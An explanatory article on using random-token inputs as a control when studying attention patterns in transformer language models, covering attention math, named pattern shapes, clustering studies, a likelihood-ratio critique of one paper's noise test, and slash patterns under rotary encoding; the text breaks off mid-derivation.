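# Random-token baselines for testing attention patterns in language models

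## Attention patterns, clusters and controls

A random-token baseline is a check on claims about what happens inside a language model. Researchers feed the model a sequence of random tokens (words or pieces of words) and compare its internal behaviour with its behaviour on ordinary text. Attention patterns are among the things they test this way. These are tables of weights that govern how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, moves information from one part of a text to another. Plotted as images, the tables repeatedly show the same few shapes: lines, stripes and squares. The baseline is an attempt to tell whether a shape comes from something the model computes from the text or appears whatever text goes in.

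### From queries and keys to a pattern

A transformer holds a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every token, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head is the unit that decides, for each token, how much to draw from each earlier token, and the rule it follows comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of learned weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is the score of that pair. The head turns the scores into weights and outputs a weighted average of the values. With the mask written out, as in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the rule for a whole sequence is

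$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query. $M$ is the causal mask. It adds zero to a score when the token attended to is at or before the attending token, and minus infinity when it comes later. Softmax then takes the exponential of every entry and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so masked entries become zero and each row sums to one. The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, long vectors would tend to produce scores so large that softmax put nearly all the weight on a single token.

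Take the four tokens "the cat sat down" and a head with $d_k=4$, with these invented queries and keys:

| Token | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| sat | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| down | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

The query of "sat" and the key of "cat" have a dot product of 4, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ leaves a score of 2. "Sat" scores 0 with "the" and with itself. The exponentials of 0, 2 and 0 are 1, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so "sat" gives 0.79 of its weight to "cat" and 0.11 to each of the others. The first row comes out differently. "The" has its one high score with "down", but "down" comes later and the mask removes it, along with everything else except "the" itself. The whole pattern, rounded, is:

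| Reading token | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0 |
| down | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

In this head, each token after the first attends mostly to the one before it. This is a coincidence of word order, because the high scores come from the vectors of particular words. If the words are shuffled, the high scores move with them. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, proves this in general for unmasked attention without position information.

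Positional encoding gives attention heads information about where tokens are. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) analyses the widely used rotary version, in which the model rotates each query and key through angles proportional to the token's position. The attention score therefore depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their vectors. A head can then learn queries and keys whose score peaks at a particular distance, whatever the words are.

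### The shapes and their names

The main diagonal of a pattern holds the weight each token gives to itself, so a bright main diagonal means that tokens attend mostly to themselves. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), an early study of a Google model, uses "diagonal" more loosely, for attention to the previous or next token. BERT has no causal mask, so its tokens can attend in both directions.

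A slash pattern is a line parallel to the main diagonal, which appears when every token attends to the token a fixed distance back. The small example above is a slash at distance one. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots heads of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, some with slashes at distances of zero, one and two, and others with slashes at distances beyond 500. A slash alone shows where a head attends, but not which words are there.

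A vertical stripe is a bright column, which appears when many tokens attend to the same token. *VSPrefill* (2026) describes the tokens under such stripes as anchors that keep high attention regardless of distance. If all four queries in the example had been (2, 0, 0, 0), the first column would have been 1.00, 0.88, 0.79, 0.71, and the pattern would have been a stripe on "the". Researchers call the token under a stripe an attention sink if it receives much of a head's attention regardless of its content. The sink is usually the first token of the sequence, and *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) lists it as one of the most widely discussed patterns. Stripes do not have to fall on meaningful words. Kovaleva's group found them predominantly on the special markers that BERT's input format adds at the start of a text and at the end of each segment, rather than on the nouns, verbs or negations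 the group had expected.

"Block" and "square" are the least settled names. Kovaleva's group used "block" for attention that stays within one sentence when the input has two, and *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) describes the same class as uniform attention over a sentence. *MInference 1.0* (2024), a method for speeding up long prompts, uses "block-sparse" for any pattern whose large weights cluster in patches. In models of computer code, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) found squares that have bright diagonals and recur at several sizes. Under a causal mask, a run of tokens that attends only to itself forms a triangle, and a full square has to lie below the diagonal, where one run of tokens attends to an earlier run.

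Kovaleva's group classed attention patterns with no distinct shape as "heterogeneous" and thought they were the most likely to carry linguistic information. They labelled about 400 patterns by hand and trained an image classifier on the labels. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), and the group estimated that between 32% and 61% of patterns were heterogeneous, depending on the task.

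### Why researchers cluster patterns

One pass of a text through BERT's base version produces 144 patterns, from 12 layers of 12 heads, and the code models of Katzy and colleagues produce between 720 and 1,920. Across thousands of texts, there are too many patterns to inspect by eye, so researchers want to sort similar ones into groups that they can name, count or compare between models. Sorting also has an engineering use. *MInference 1.0* assigns each head a shape so that it can skip the parts of the matrix with little weight.

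The historical example is Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?* They ran BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens and first described what individual heads did. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, for instance, and five put more than half on the next. They then measured how far apart every pair of heads lay:

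$$d(H_i,H_j)=\sum_{\text{token}}\mathrm{JS}\big(H_i(\text{token}),\,H_j(\text{token})\big).$$

Here $H_i(\text{token})$ is the row of weights that head $i$ produces for a token, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions $p$ and $r$. With $m=(p+r)/2$ as their average,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,r)=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k r_k\ln\frac{r_k}{m_k}.$$

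It is zero when the two rows are identical and has a maximum of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, reached when no token has weight in both rows. The slash head and the stripe head of the small example have identical rows for "the" and "cat". Their rows differ by 0.293 on "sat" and 0.265 on "down", so the distance between the heads is the sum, 0.558.

The 144 heads give 10,296 pairwise distances. Clark and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which places each head as a point on a flat plot so that distances on the plot match the measured ones as closely as possible. Several clear clusters appeared, many of them containing heads whose behaviour the earlier analysis had identified. Heads from the same layer tended to lie near each other.

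The distance measure compares heads token by token on the same text, so a slash head that attends one token back would be far from one that attends two tokens back, even though their images show the same kind of pattern. A two-dimensional plot also has to distort some of the distances. The researchers identified the clusters by eye, without a clustering algorithm.

### Where a shape can come from

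Suppose a clustering does return a tight group of similar patterns. The shape they share could have come from four places.

Some attention patterns depend on the input. *MInference 1.0* reports that the positions of stripes and slashes shift with the content of the prompt. In models that process images as grids of patches, *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) classed vertical and block patterns as content-relevant because their position depended on the picture, while diagonal and horizontal patterns were often the same for any picture.

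The learned weights are another source. Training sets the matrices that produce queries and keys, and it can result in a head that has the same attention pattern on almost any text. Barbero and colleagues show two such heads in Google's Gemma 7B, one in the last layer where each token attends to itself and one in the first layer where each token attends to the previous token.

The architecture limits which attention patterns the weights can produce, and it creates some features whatever the weights are. The first row of a causally masked pattern is always a single 1, for every input and every model. Even if a head gave all pairs the same score, the mask would cause earlier tokens to receive more weight on average. Over four tokens, the first would receive an average weight of 0.52 per row and the last 0.06. The possible patterns also depend on positional encoding. Barbero and colleagues prove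 that a head without it cannot form the diagonal and previous-token patterns they found in Gemma.

Finally, pattern counts depend on how researchers process the raw attention weights before classifying them. Two reasonable corrections can change the number of block patterns in opposite directions. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) reclassified BERT's patterns after removing the component of the weights that cannot affect a head's output, and found fewer vertical patterns and more block and diagonal ones. *When BERT Plays the Lottery* instead scaled each weight by the size of the vector it multiplies, and found more diagonal patterns but fewer blocks.

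### The controls

A control changes one of these sources and holds the others fixed as far as possible. Five come up repeatedly.

| Control | What the researcher does | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Random-token input | Draws every token independently and uniformly from the model's vocabulary | The input, entirely |
| Matched control | Keeps chosen properties of real text and destroys others | Chosen properties of the input |
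| Randomised-weight control | Runs the same analysis on a model of the same architecture with random weights | The learned weights |
| Test of the clustering | Repeats the grouping with other settings, or on data built to contain no groups | The analysis, or the data that enters it |
| Ablation | Removes or fixes a component's contribution and records how the output changes | One part of the trained model |

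In a random-token input from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each token has probability $1/V$ at every position, independently of the other tokens. The input has no grammar or meaning, and common and rare words are equally likely. A variant, repeated random tokens, adds an exact copy of the random sequence after the original, so that repetition is the only regularity. Shuffling the words of a real text gives a simple matched control that preserves word frequencies but not word order.

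Clark and colleagues ran an early randomised-weight control, though they tested syntax rather than the shapes of attention patterns. They trained a small classifier to predict from BERT's attention which word each word depends on grammatically, and it got 77% right. When they kept BERT's learned vectors for words and positions but randomised all its other weights, the figure fell to 30%, close to the 26% from always choosing the next word to the right. A randomised-weight control therefore has to specify how much of the model is randomised. No control in the table varies the architecture, which would require training another model, for instance one with a different positional encoding.

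Testing the clustering requires a null model, which describes what the analysis would return if the claimed structure were absent. A single measurement can also be compared with a null model. BERT's separator marker typically occurs twice in a segment of 128 tokens, so it would receive about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly. Clark and colleagues compared that figure with the share they measured in layers 6 to 10, which was over half.

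Unlike the other four, ablation has the researcher measure the model's output rather than the attention pattern. Kovaleva and colleagues switched off attention in selected heads of BERT and found that performance on some tasks improved, by as much as 3.2 percentage points.

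## The view that patterns missing under noise mark real computation

Katzy and colleagues fed random tokens, which they call noise, to three code models to learn whether the shapes they had found in attention patterns on Java programs depended on the programs. The noise patterns they displayed contained no squares, and they suggested that squares may therefore indicate heads that do something meaningful with code. The finding takes up one row of images and a few sentences in a much larger paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2026. Researchers can easily adopt the same reasoning without noticing, but how far it holds depends on a few quantities they could measure.

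### Collecting and grouping the patterns

The group wanted to find the attention heads that deserve close study with little computation. Methods that trace a model's computation step by step take a lot of computing time, and they often rely on prompts that researchers write for the purpose, so their results may not carry over to ordinary inputs. Attention patterns are easy to collect because the model computes them anyway. Source code suited the project because a parser can find every closing bracket or number in a large collection of files, providing thousands of comparable test cases without anyone writing a prompt.

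The three models belong to the StarCoder2 family and have about 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. According to BigCode's *starcoder2 7b*, the model card for the middle size, training covered 17 programming languages and used a fill-in-the-middle objective, in which the model predicts a missing piece of code from the code on both sides of it. Katzy and colleagues chose this family because its makers disclosed the training data, so the group could take its Java files from a dataset that excludes anything StarCoder2 was trained on.

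To collect patterns, the group hid a span of 3 to 10 tokens at a random place in a Java file and cut the input to 256 tokens, so every head produced a 256-by-256 pattern. They kept patterns only when the model predicted the hidden code correctly. From each pass they kept a quarter of the heads in every layer, which left room for more varied files. This gave them 72 million patterns.

They then trained an image model, AP-MAE (Attention Pattern – Masked Autoencoder), on the patterns. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, and to do this well it has to form an internal summary of the whole image. AP-MAE divides a pattern into tiles of 32 by 32 weights and discards the tiles entirely above the main diagonal, which the causal mask leaves empty. This reduces the 64 tiles to 36. Training hides half of the tiles, and the model learns to reconstruct them.

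Before training, the group replaced every attention weight with its natural logarithm. A few tokens usually receive most of a head's attention, so without this step the reconstruction error would have depended almost entirely on them. An identical model trained on unscaled patterns produced corrupted reconstructions. The logarithm preserves the order of the weights but makes the step from 0.0001 to 0.001 look as large as the step from 0.1 to 1. A shape that stands out in a scaled image can therefore consist of very small weights, which usually contribute little to the head's output.

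The trained encoders worked fairly well on models they had not been trained on. Their average reconstruction error ranged from 0.00707 to 0.00759 on patterns from their own StarCoder2 model and from 0.00755 to 0.01005 on patterns from the other two. This suggests that the three models produce similar shapes, although the group did not report separate errors for squares or any other shape.

For the clustering, the group prepared 11 tasks. Nine asked the model to fill in a particular kind of code:

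- an identifier, which is a name the programmer has chosen
- a literal value (three tasks, for true-or-false values, strings and numbers)
- an operator (three tasks, for Boolean, arithmetic and assignment operators)
- the end of a statement (two tasks, for closing brackets and line endings)

The tenth task hid a random span, as in the training data. The eleventh, the noise task, used random-token inputs of the same length as the other tasks' inputs.

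Each task had 10,000 inputs, and this time the group kept the patterns of every head. For the ten tasks on real code, the inputs were split evenly between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong. AP-MAE turned each pattern into 512 numbers. UMAP, a method that shortens lists of numbers while trying to keep similar items close together, reduced these to 8, and HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, grouped points that lay densely together. The largest model alone produced 211.2 million patterns, too many to cluster at once, so the group ran the procedure separately for each head, on about 110,000 patterns at a time. That equals 10,000 inputs for each of 11 tasks, so the noise patterns were clustered with the code patterns and made up one eleventh of each head's data.

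Most heads in the smallest model had only a few clusters. The middle model, with 7 billion parameters, had far more variety, especially in its later layers. The largest model had fewer highly varied heads than the middle one.

### What appeared under noise

Katzy and colleagues display their results as three rows of five images, and each image in the top row represents a different cluster. One has a strong diagonal with fainter bands beside it. The group compared it to an induction head, a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Two have vertical stripes. The other two have squares of very different sizes, and the group knew of no earlier description of them.

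The middle row shows five patterns from the cluster with the strong diagonal. The lines differ in brightness and position, but the general shape is the same. The group took this as evidence that AP-MAE can recognise a shape even when the order of the tokens changes its position.

The bottom row shows five patterns from the noise task. The group could make out only a few structures in them. One image closely resembled the diagonal cluster in the row above, and it was the most similar pattern they could find. None of the five contained squares, so they infer that squares "may serve as strong indicators of heads engaging in meaningful computation", and they call this a promising direction for future research.

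The group does not define "meaningful computation", which could refer to any of three claims. The weakest is that the squares depend on which tokens the model receives. A stronger claim is that the head is working out something about the program, such as which statements belong to the same block. The strongest is that the model also uses the result when it predicts the missing code. The noise task bears directly on the weakest claim. The group introduces the task as a way to separate patterns that reflect meaningful structure from patterns that arise whatever the input is. This division leaves out patterns that depend on the input in some trivial way, and much of the disagreement about random-token baselines is over how common those patterns are.

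### The case for noise as a negative control

Random-token input is most convincing when researchers use it as a negative control. A chemist who tests river water for lead, for example, also tests pure water. If the pure water tests positive, the result from the river is worthless, because the procedure produces positives even when there is no lead.

The noise task uses the same weights, architecture and input length as the Java task, so only the tokens differ. If a head produces squares on Java but never on random tokens, the tokens must be responsible for the difference. This conclusion doesn't require a theory of what the head does. It rules out the possibility that the squares come from the causal mask or the positional encoding alone, or that the head's learned queries and keys would produce squares on any text.

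These possibilities matter because many heads behave in much the same way on most inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured how much attention each head gives to the first token when the model is about to make a prediction, and found that between 35% and 63% of all heads use that token as an attention sink. A researcher who clustered the attention patterns of such models would find a large, tidy group of stripes and could easily mistake it for a discovery about the texts.

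Some regularities of this kind are invisible in an image, such as the sum that softmax divides by in each row (9.39 for "sat" in the earlier example). *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) examined this sum in heads whose attention decays slowly with distance, using 1,000 texts from a collection of web pages. When the attending token was "the", the sum was quite consistent across texts, so the rest of the text had little effect on how much weight a given score produced. But all 1,000 texts were ordinary writing, and the typical size of the sum depends on which tokens are common, so the sum may not be as consistent on random tokens.

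Noise also has practical advantages. It can expose a dependence that nobody had thought to look for, because random tokens remove indentation, grammar, repeated names and all other structure at once. Without noise, a researcher who wants to test whether squares depend on indentation has to think of indentation first and then build inputs without it. Random tokens also need no labels, and each input takes a single pass through the model.

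The researcher also learns less because the change is so broad. If the squares vanish, something about Java was needed to produce them, but the experiment doesn't show what. Concluding from this that the squares come from meaningful computation is a probabilistic inference, which is easier to assess with the probabilities written out.

### The argument as a likelihood ratio

Let $C$ be the claim that a shape comes from a head working out something about the program, and let $D$ be the observation that the shape disappears under noise. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

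$$\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(\text{not }C\mid D)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid\text{not }C)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the disappearance if the shape reflects computation on the program, divided by its probability if the shape does not. If the ratio is 1, the disappearance is not evidence either way. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one.

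The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of $P(D\mid C)$ to $P(D\mid \text{not } C)$. The numerator is plausibly high, because a head that matches variable names across a program has nothing to match in random tokens, so its pattern should disappear. The denominator covers two kinds of pattern. Fixed patterns appear on nearly any input and should survive noise. Incidental patterns depend on the tokens but don't reflect any work on the program. A head that attends only within the text between two newlines or brackets might be an example. Incidental patterns should vanish under noise about as often as computational ones.

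Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a researcher has 200 shapes, and 100 of them reflect computation. Of these 100, 90 disappear under noise. Of the other 100, 70 are fixed and 30 are incidental. Noise removes a tenth of the fixed shapes (7) and nine tenths of the incidental ones (27), so 34 of the 100 non-computational shapes disappear. The likelihood ratio is $0.90/0.34\approx2.6$. Of the 124 shapes that disappear, 90 reflect computation, so a shape's disappearance raises the probability that it reflects computation from 50% to 73%.

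The result depends heavily on how many of the non-computational shapes are incidental:

| Incidental share of the non-computational shapes | Non-computational shapes that disappear, out of 100 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of computation after disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 30% | 34 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 80% | 74 | 1.2 | 55% |

Treating disappearance as strong evidence amounts to believing that the top row is close to the truth. The strength of the evidence is also limited by how many non-computational shapes are incidental. If a share $q$ of them is incidental, and these disappear as often as computational shapes do, then the denominator of the likelihood ratio is at least $q\,P(D\mid C)$ and the ratio cannot exceed $1/q$. This limit is 3.3 when $q=0.3$ and 1.25 when $q=0.8$. More random inputs would make the researcher surer that a shape disappears, but raising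 the limit would require a control that separates incidental shapes from computational ones.

A modest ratio can still be useful. Katzy and colleagues present their method as a way to select heads for more detailed study, and a selection method only has to improve the odds. If 100 of 1,000 shapes reflect computation, then at the rates from the worked case, noise would remove 90 of those 100 and 306 of the other 900. A researcher who examined only the shapes that disappeared would have 396 to study instead of 1,000, and would find computation in 23% of them instead of 10%, but would miss 10 real cases. That makes the method useful for deciding where to look first, but 23% is poor support for a statement about what square patterns are.

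In the same case with 200 shapes, 10 computational and 66 non-computational shapes survive noise, so a surviving shape has only a 13% chance of reflecting computation. A researcher who finds that too low has to assume that fewer than nine in ten computational shapes disappear, which also weakens the evidence from disappearance. If only half of the computational shapes disappeared and nothing else changed, the likelihood ratio would drop from 2.6 to about 1.5.

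For some shapes, researchers can rule out the fixed explanation without using noise. If a square moves when the Java file changes, its position depends on the tokens. The diagonal cluster in the middle row of images moves this way. The group says the squares vary in size and frequency between heads, but does not say whether a single head's squares move from one program to the next. If they do, a strictly fixed shape was unlikely from the start, and most of the remaining non-computational explanations are incidental. The relevant row of the table would then be nearer the bottom, and the noise task would add little to what the Java files already showed.

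### How much five images can show

The calculation so far assumes that squares disappear under noise. The evidence for this is five images that Katzy and colleagues examined by eye. The three models have 3,792 heads in total, and with 10,000 noise inputs per model they would produce about 38 million noise patterns. The group does not report how often squares appear in these patterns or, for comparison, in patterns from Java inputs.

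The missing Java rate matters because five images without a square are good evidence of a change only if squares are very common on Java. Suppose noise had no effect on squares and the five images were a random draw. If squares appeared in 5% of patterns on any input, the chance of finding none in five would be 77%. At 20% it would be 33%, and at 50% it would be 3%.

Five images are also too few to put a tight limit on how often squares occur under noise. If 45% of noise patterns contained squares, a random sample of five would still contain none about one time in twenty. By the same standard, finding no squares in 10,000 noise patterns from one head would put the limit at about 0.03%.

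Even these figures are valid only if the five patterns were drawn at random, and the group does not explain how it chose them. Its remark about the most similar pattern it could find suggests that it looked through more than five and picked one for its resemblance to the diagonal cluster. If the researchers searched many noise patterns and saw no squares, the absence is better supported than the figure suggests, but readers can't tell how many they searched.

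The paper also does not identify the heads that produced the five noise patterns. This is probably the most serious gap, because shapes differ so much between heads. If those heads never produce squares on Java either, their lack of squares under noise is not evidence that squares mark real computation. A study could fix this by choosing heads that often produce squares on Java, giving the same heads random tokens, and reporting how often each head produces squares on each input.

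Such a comparison needs a rule for what counts as a square, and the clusters do not provide one. The two square patterns in the top row look alike but belong to different clusters. The group attributes this to how masked autoencoders represent an image, which is as a whole rather than as parts that can recur at different sizes. Counting the noise inputs in each cluster would have been a start, since the clustering had already produced the data, but squares could be spread over many clusters. The alternative is to label patterns by hand, as Kovaleva's group did for BERT. The labellers should not know which patterns come from noise, since someone who expects random tokens to produce a mess is more likely to overlook a faint square.

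Measuring AP-MAE's reconstruction error on noise patterns would have required no labelling, and would have shown how far they differ from the patterns it learned from. LaughingLogits' *AP-MAE-SC2-15B*, the model card for the largest model's encoder, states that training used patterns from gaps in Java code, so the encoder did not learn from noise patterns. A high error would confirm that noise changes attention patterns in general, but not that squares in particular are gone. The paper gives reconstruction errors for every pairing of encoder and model, but none for the noise task.

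The rest of the paper barely uses the noise task. The group excluded this task when training a classifier to predict from attention patterns whether the model's answer was correct, because a random sequence has no correct continuation. The two appendices cover only the ten tasks on real code and give no count of noise patterns. The group chose heads for the head-removal experiment by their importance to the classifier, so the experiment does not test whether heads with squares matter.

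Researchers can also measure how much a head depends on its input without specifying a pattern shape to look for. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) scores each head by how far its attention deviates from a mean-field prediction, which replaces the particular context with an average one. From natural text to repeated text, the scores of four induction heads rose by between 0.48 and 0.64, the largest increases of any heads. Scores fell for heads that attend by position, including one in layer 2 that dropped from 0.395 to 0.166. A score like this measures how much a head's behaviour has changed rather than whether a shape has vanished, and anyone can recompute it.

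In the same results, the induction heads scored in the bottom third of the network on natural text, because natural text seldom contains the kind of repetition they respond to. Judged on that text alone, they would look like some of the least input-dependent heads in the model, although their function is to respond to the input. A head can lose a pattern under noise only if it showed that pattern on real text. Heads whose triggers are rare in Java would show little difference between Java and random tokens, so a researcher who selected heads by whether their patterns disappeared under noise would miss them.

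Katzy and colleagues leave the meaning of the squares to later work. They suggest that convolutional networks, image models that detect small local features, would be better at locating squares of any size anywhere in a pattern. They also call for classifying attention patterns in more detail, testing inputs longer or shorter than 256 tokens, and extending the method from Java to natural language, where automatic parsing is less reliable. They acknowledge that their method identifies patterns without explaining them, and they recommend combining it with methods that trace mechanisms in detail. Their code and trained encoders are public, so another group could measure how often squares appear under noise without retraining the encoders.

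## The view that patterns surviving noise can be real too

Two common attention patterns, slashes and sinks, survive random tokens in most of the models tested, yet both result from training and have a plausible use. This suggests that a pattern may be of interest even if it survives random tokens, contrary to the reasoning behind Katzy and colleagues' noise task. By that reasoning, the diagonal still present in one of the five noise patterns they displayed is of no interest.

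The argument is that a head's output depends on its values as well as its attention pattern. Suppose a head gives all its weight to the previous token on every input. Its pattern is the same for a Java file, a novel and random tokens, but its output at each position comes from the previous token's value, so it changes with the text. Other heads can use this output. Cheng and colleagues point out that induction heads depend on a head of this kind, which carries information about the previous token to each position. A noise test would show that such a head's pattern is fixed, but not that the head does nothing with the text.

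This view raises the estimated chance that a surviving shape reflects computation. In the earlier example of 200 shapes, that chance was only 13%, assuming noise removes nine in ten computational shapes. Suppose computation also includes carrying information along fixed routes, and 40 of the 100 computational shapes belong to heads that do this. If noise removes a tenth of these 40 and nine tenths of the other 60, then 42 computational shapes survive alongside the same 66 non-computational ones, and the chance rises to 39%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the estimate can depend heavily on whether fixed patterns count as artefacts.

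### Slash patterns on random tokens

To measure slashes, Cheng and colleagues defined an average slash score. For a distance of $\Delta$ tokens it is

$$\text{average slash score}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N}A_{i,\,i-\Delta}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, $A_{i,i-\Delta}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to the token $\Delta$ places back, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. The group called a head slash-dominant if the score reached 0.1. They computed it on 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a benchmark of tasks on long documents, and cut each prompt to 6,000 tokens. They left out weights that involved the first four positions, because early tokens often receive unusually large amounts of attention.

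If a head spread its attention evenly, token $i$ would give $1/i$ to each token it can see, and the average over 6,000 rows would be about 0.0015. The threshold is roughly 65 times that, but it is still lenient in one respect, since a head that just reaches it sends 90% of its attention elsewhere. A head that gives a tenth of its weight to the previous token in every row also gets the same score as one that gives all of its weight to the previous token in a tenth of the rows, even though the second head would be responding to something in the text.

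The group then gave the same heads 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens and divided each head's score on random tokens by its score on ordinary text. Most ratios were above one half, and many were above one. Some of the heads they list are:

| Model | Head | Distance | Ordinary text | Random tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | layer 0, head 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-7B | layer 13, head 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.752 | 2.26 |
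| Llama3-8B | layer 12, head 12 | 0 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.96 |
| Llama3-8B | layer 1, head 20 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 2.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 13, head 13 | 1 | 0.664 | 0.904 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 0, head 5 | 2 | 0.192 | 0.100 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 6, head 15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.43 |

For each model and each distance from zero to four, the group reports scores for up to three heads, chosen for their high scores on text. That gives 38 pairs of scores. The random-token score is higher in 19 of them, the same to three decimal places in 5 and lower in 14. Five heads drop below 0.1 on random tokens, all at distances of three or four, where their scores on text were already low. These five fail the group's definition of generalising to new inputs, which requires a head to pass the same 0.1 threshold. The group instead argues that most slash-dominant heads still qualify if the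 threshold is halved to 0.05. That is reasonable for heads that retain much of their score, but it makes survival a matter of degree.

Slashes at long distances behave similarly. For distances between 500 and 5,000 tokens, the group lowered the threshold to 0.001, five times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 5,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B has heads with slashes at 804, 937 and 1,934 tokens back, and all three remained visible on random tokens.

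Some heads' scores doubled on random tokens, plausibly because ordinary text contains more tokens that partly match these heads' queries and draw weight away from the slash. If so, ordinary text was obscuring a regularity that is easier to see with random tokens.

Testing on random tokens also rules out a more trivial source of slashes. Neighbouring words in a text are often related, so attention tends to gather near the diagonal even in heads that don't track distance. Cheng and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.001 would label almost every head slash-dominant at distances below ten, and they attributed this to related words being close together. Neighbouring random tokens aren't related in this way, so a short-distance slash that survives on them is better evidence that a head attends by distance than the same slash observed on text alone.

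### How distance alone can set the pattern

Rotary positional encoding works on pairs of entries in each query and key. Pair $\ell$ has its own frequency $\theta_\ell$, the angle by which it turns for each step along the sequence. At position $i$ the model has turned the query's pair by $i\theta_\ell$, and at position $j$ it has turned the key's pair by $j\theta_\ell$. The dot product of the two pairs is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and that angle depends on $i-j$. Adding up the pairs gives

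$$\text{score}(i,j)=\sum_{\ell}A_\ell\cos\big(\theta_\ell(i-j)+\varphi_\ell\big).$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the product of the two lengths (not an entry of the pattern), and $\varphi_\ell$ is the angle between the pairs before rotation. In general, both depend on which tokens are at $i$ and $j$. If every token had the same query and the same key, both would be constant for each $\ell$, and the score would depend only on distance. Every row would then peak at the same distance, so the peaks would form a slash whatever the tokens were.

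Cheng and colleagues found that slash-dominant heads come close to this. They measured the share of the total squared size of a head's queries that lies along a single direction, where 1 means that all the queries point along one line. For the Qwen head in layer 18 that attends almost entirely to the current token, the share was 0.986 for the queries but only 0.215 for the vectors the head computed them from. For the Llama head in layer 1 whose score more than doubled under noise, the two figures were 0.978 and 0.388. In each model, either the queries or the keys of slash-dominant heads averaged above 0.9. The lengths of the queries and keys also varied little between tokens, so the heads' weights remove nearly all of the wide variation among the tokens.

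A small invented example shows how a few cosines make a slash. Three pairs have frequencies of 2, 1 and 0.5 radians per token, each with an amplitude of 2, and the angles $\varphi_\ell$ make all three cosines peak at a distance of one. The score is 6 at distance one, 2.00 at distances zero and two, and −1.06, 0.08 and −2.43 at distances three to five. After softmax, the sixth token gives 96% of its weight to the fifth. If the pair with frequency 2 stops turning, it contributes the same amount at every distance, and the weight on the fifth token falls to about 60%. High frequencies matter most because slow cosines barely change between neighbouring tokens, so they can't separate them.

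The group ran the corresponding experiment on the real models by dividing the frequencies into high, medium and low bands and stopping the rotation for about a tenth of all frequencies, taken from one band at a time. In the same Llama head from layer 1, the slash score fell from 0.333 to 0.035 when they stopped high frequencies, but barely changed when they stopped medium ones (0.331) or low ones (0.341). The difference between bands was less clear elsewhere, and one Gemma head in layer 19 dropped from 0.364 to 0.282 whichever band they changed. Still, this is stronger evidence than survival under noise, because the group altered the proposed cause and saw the slash weaken.

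Slashes at distance zero need more caution, because a head could produce one by matching content if each token's query fits its own key better than any other. Random tokens would not disrupt such a slash. In 6,000 draws from a vocabulary of about 150,000, few tokens repeat, so each token's best match is still itself. A Gemma head in layer 26 scores 1.000 at distance zero on both ordinary text and random tokens, but only 0.775 of its queries' squared size and 0.726 of its keys' lie along one direction, so its slash may rely partly on content. A pattern that survives random tokens does not need ordinary text, but it may still depend on the tokens themselves.

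### Averaging over random sequences

Cheng and colleagues also plotted each head's attention averaged over the 500 random prompts. A single random prompt contains accidental matches between tokens, but these fall in different places each time, so averaging smooths out their effect and leaves the part of the pattern that depends on position.

For a head in the first layer the reasoning can be exact. Each query is the average query $\bar q$ plus a deviation that depends on its token, and each key is the average key $\bar k$ plus a deviation of its own. When the tokens at $i$ and $j$ are independent, the deviations are independent too and average to zero. Leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the average score for two different positions is therefore

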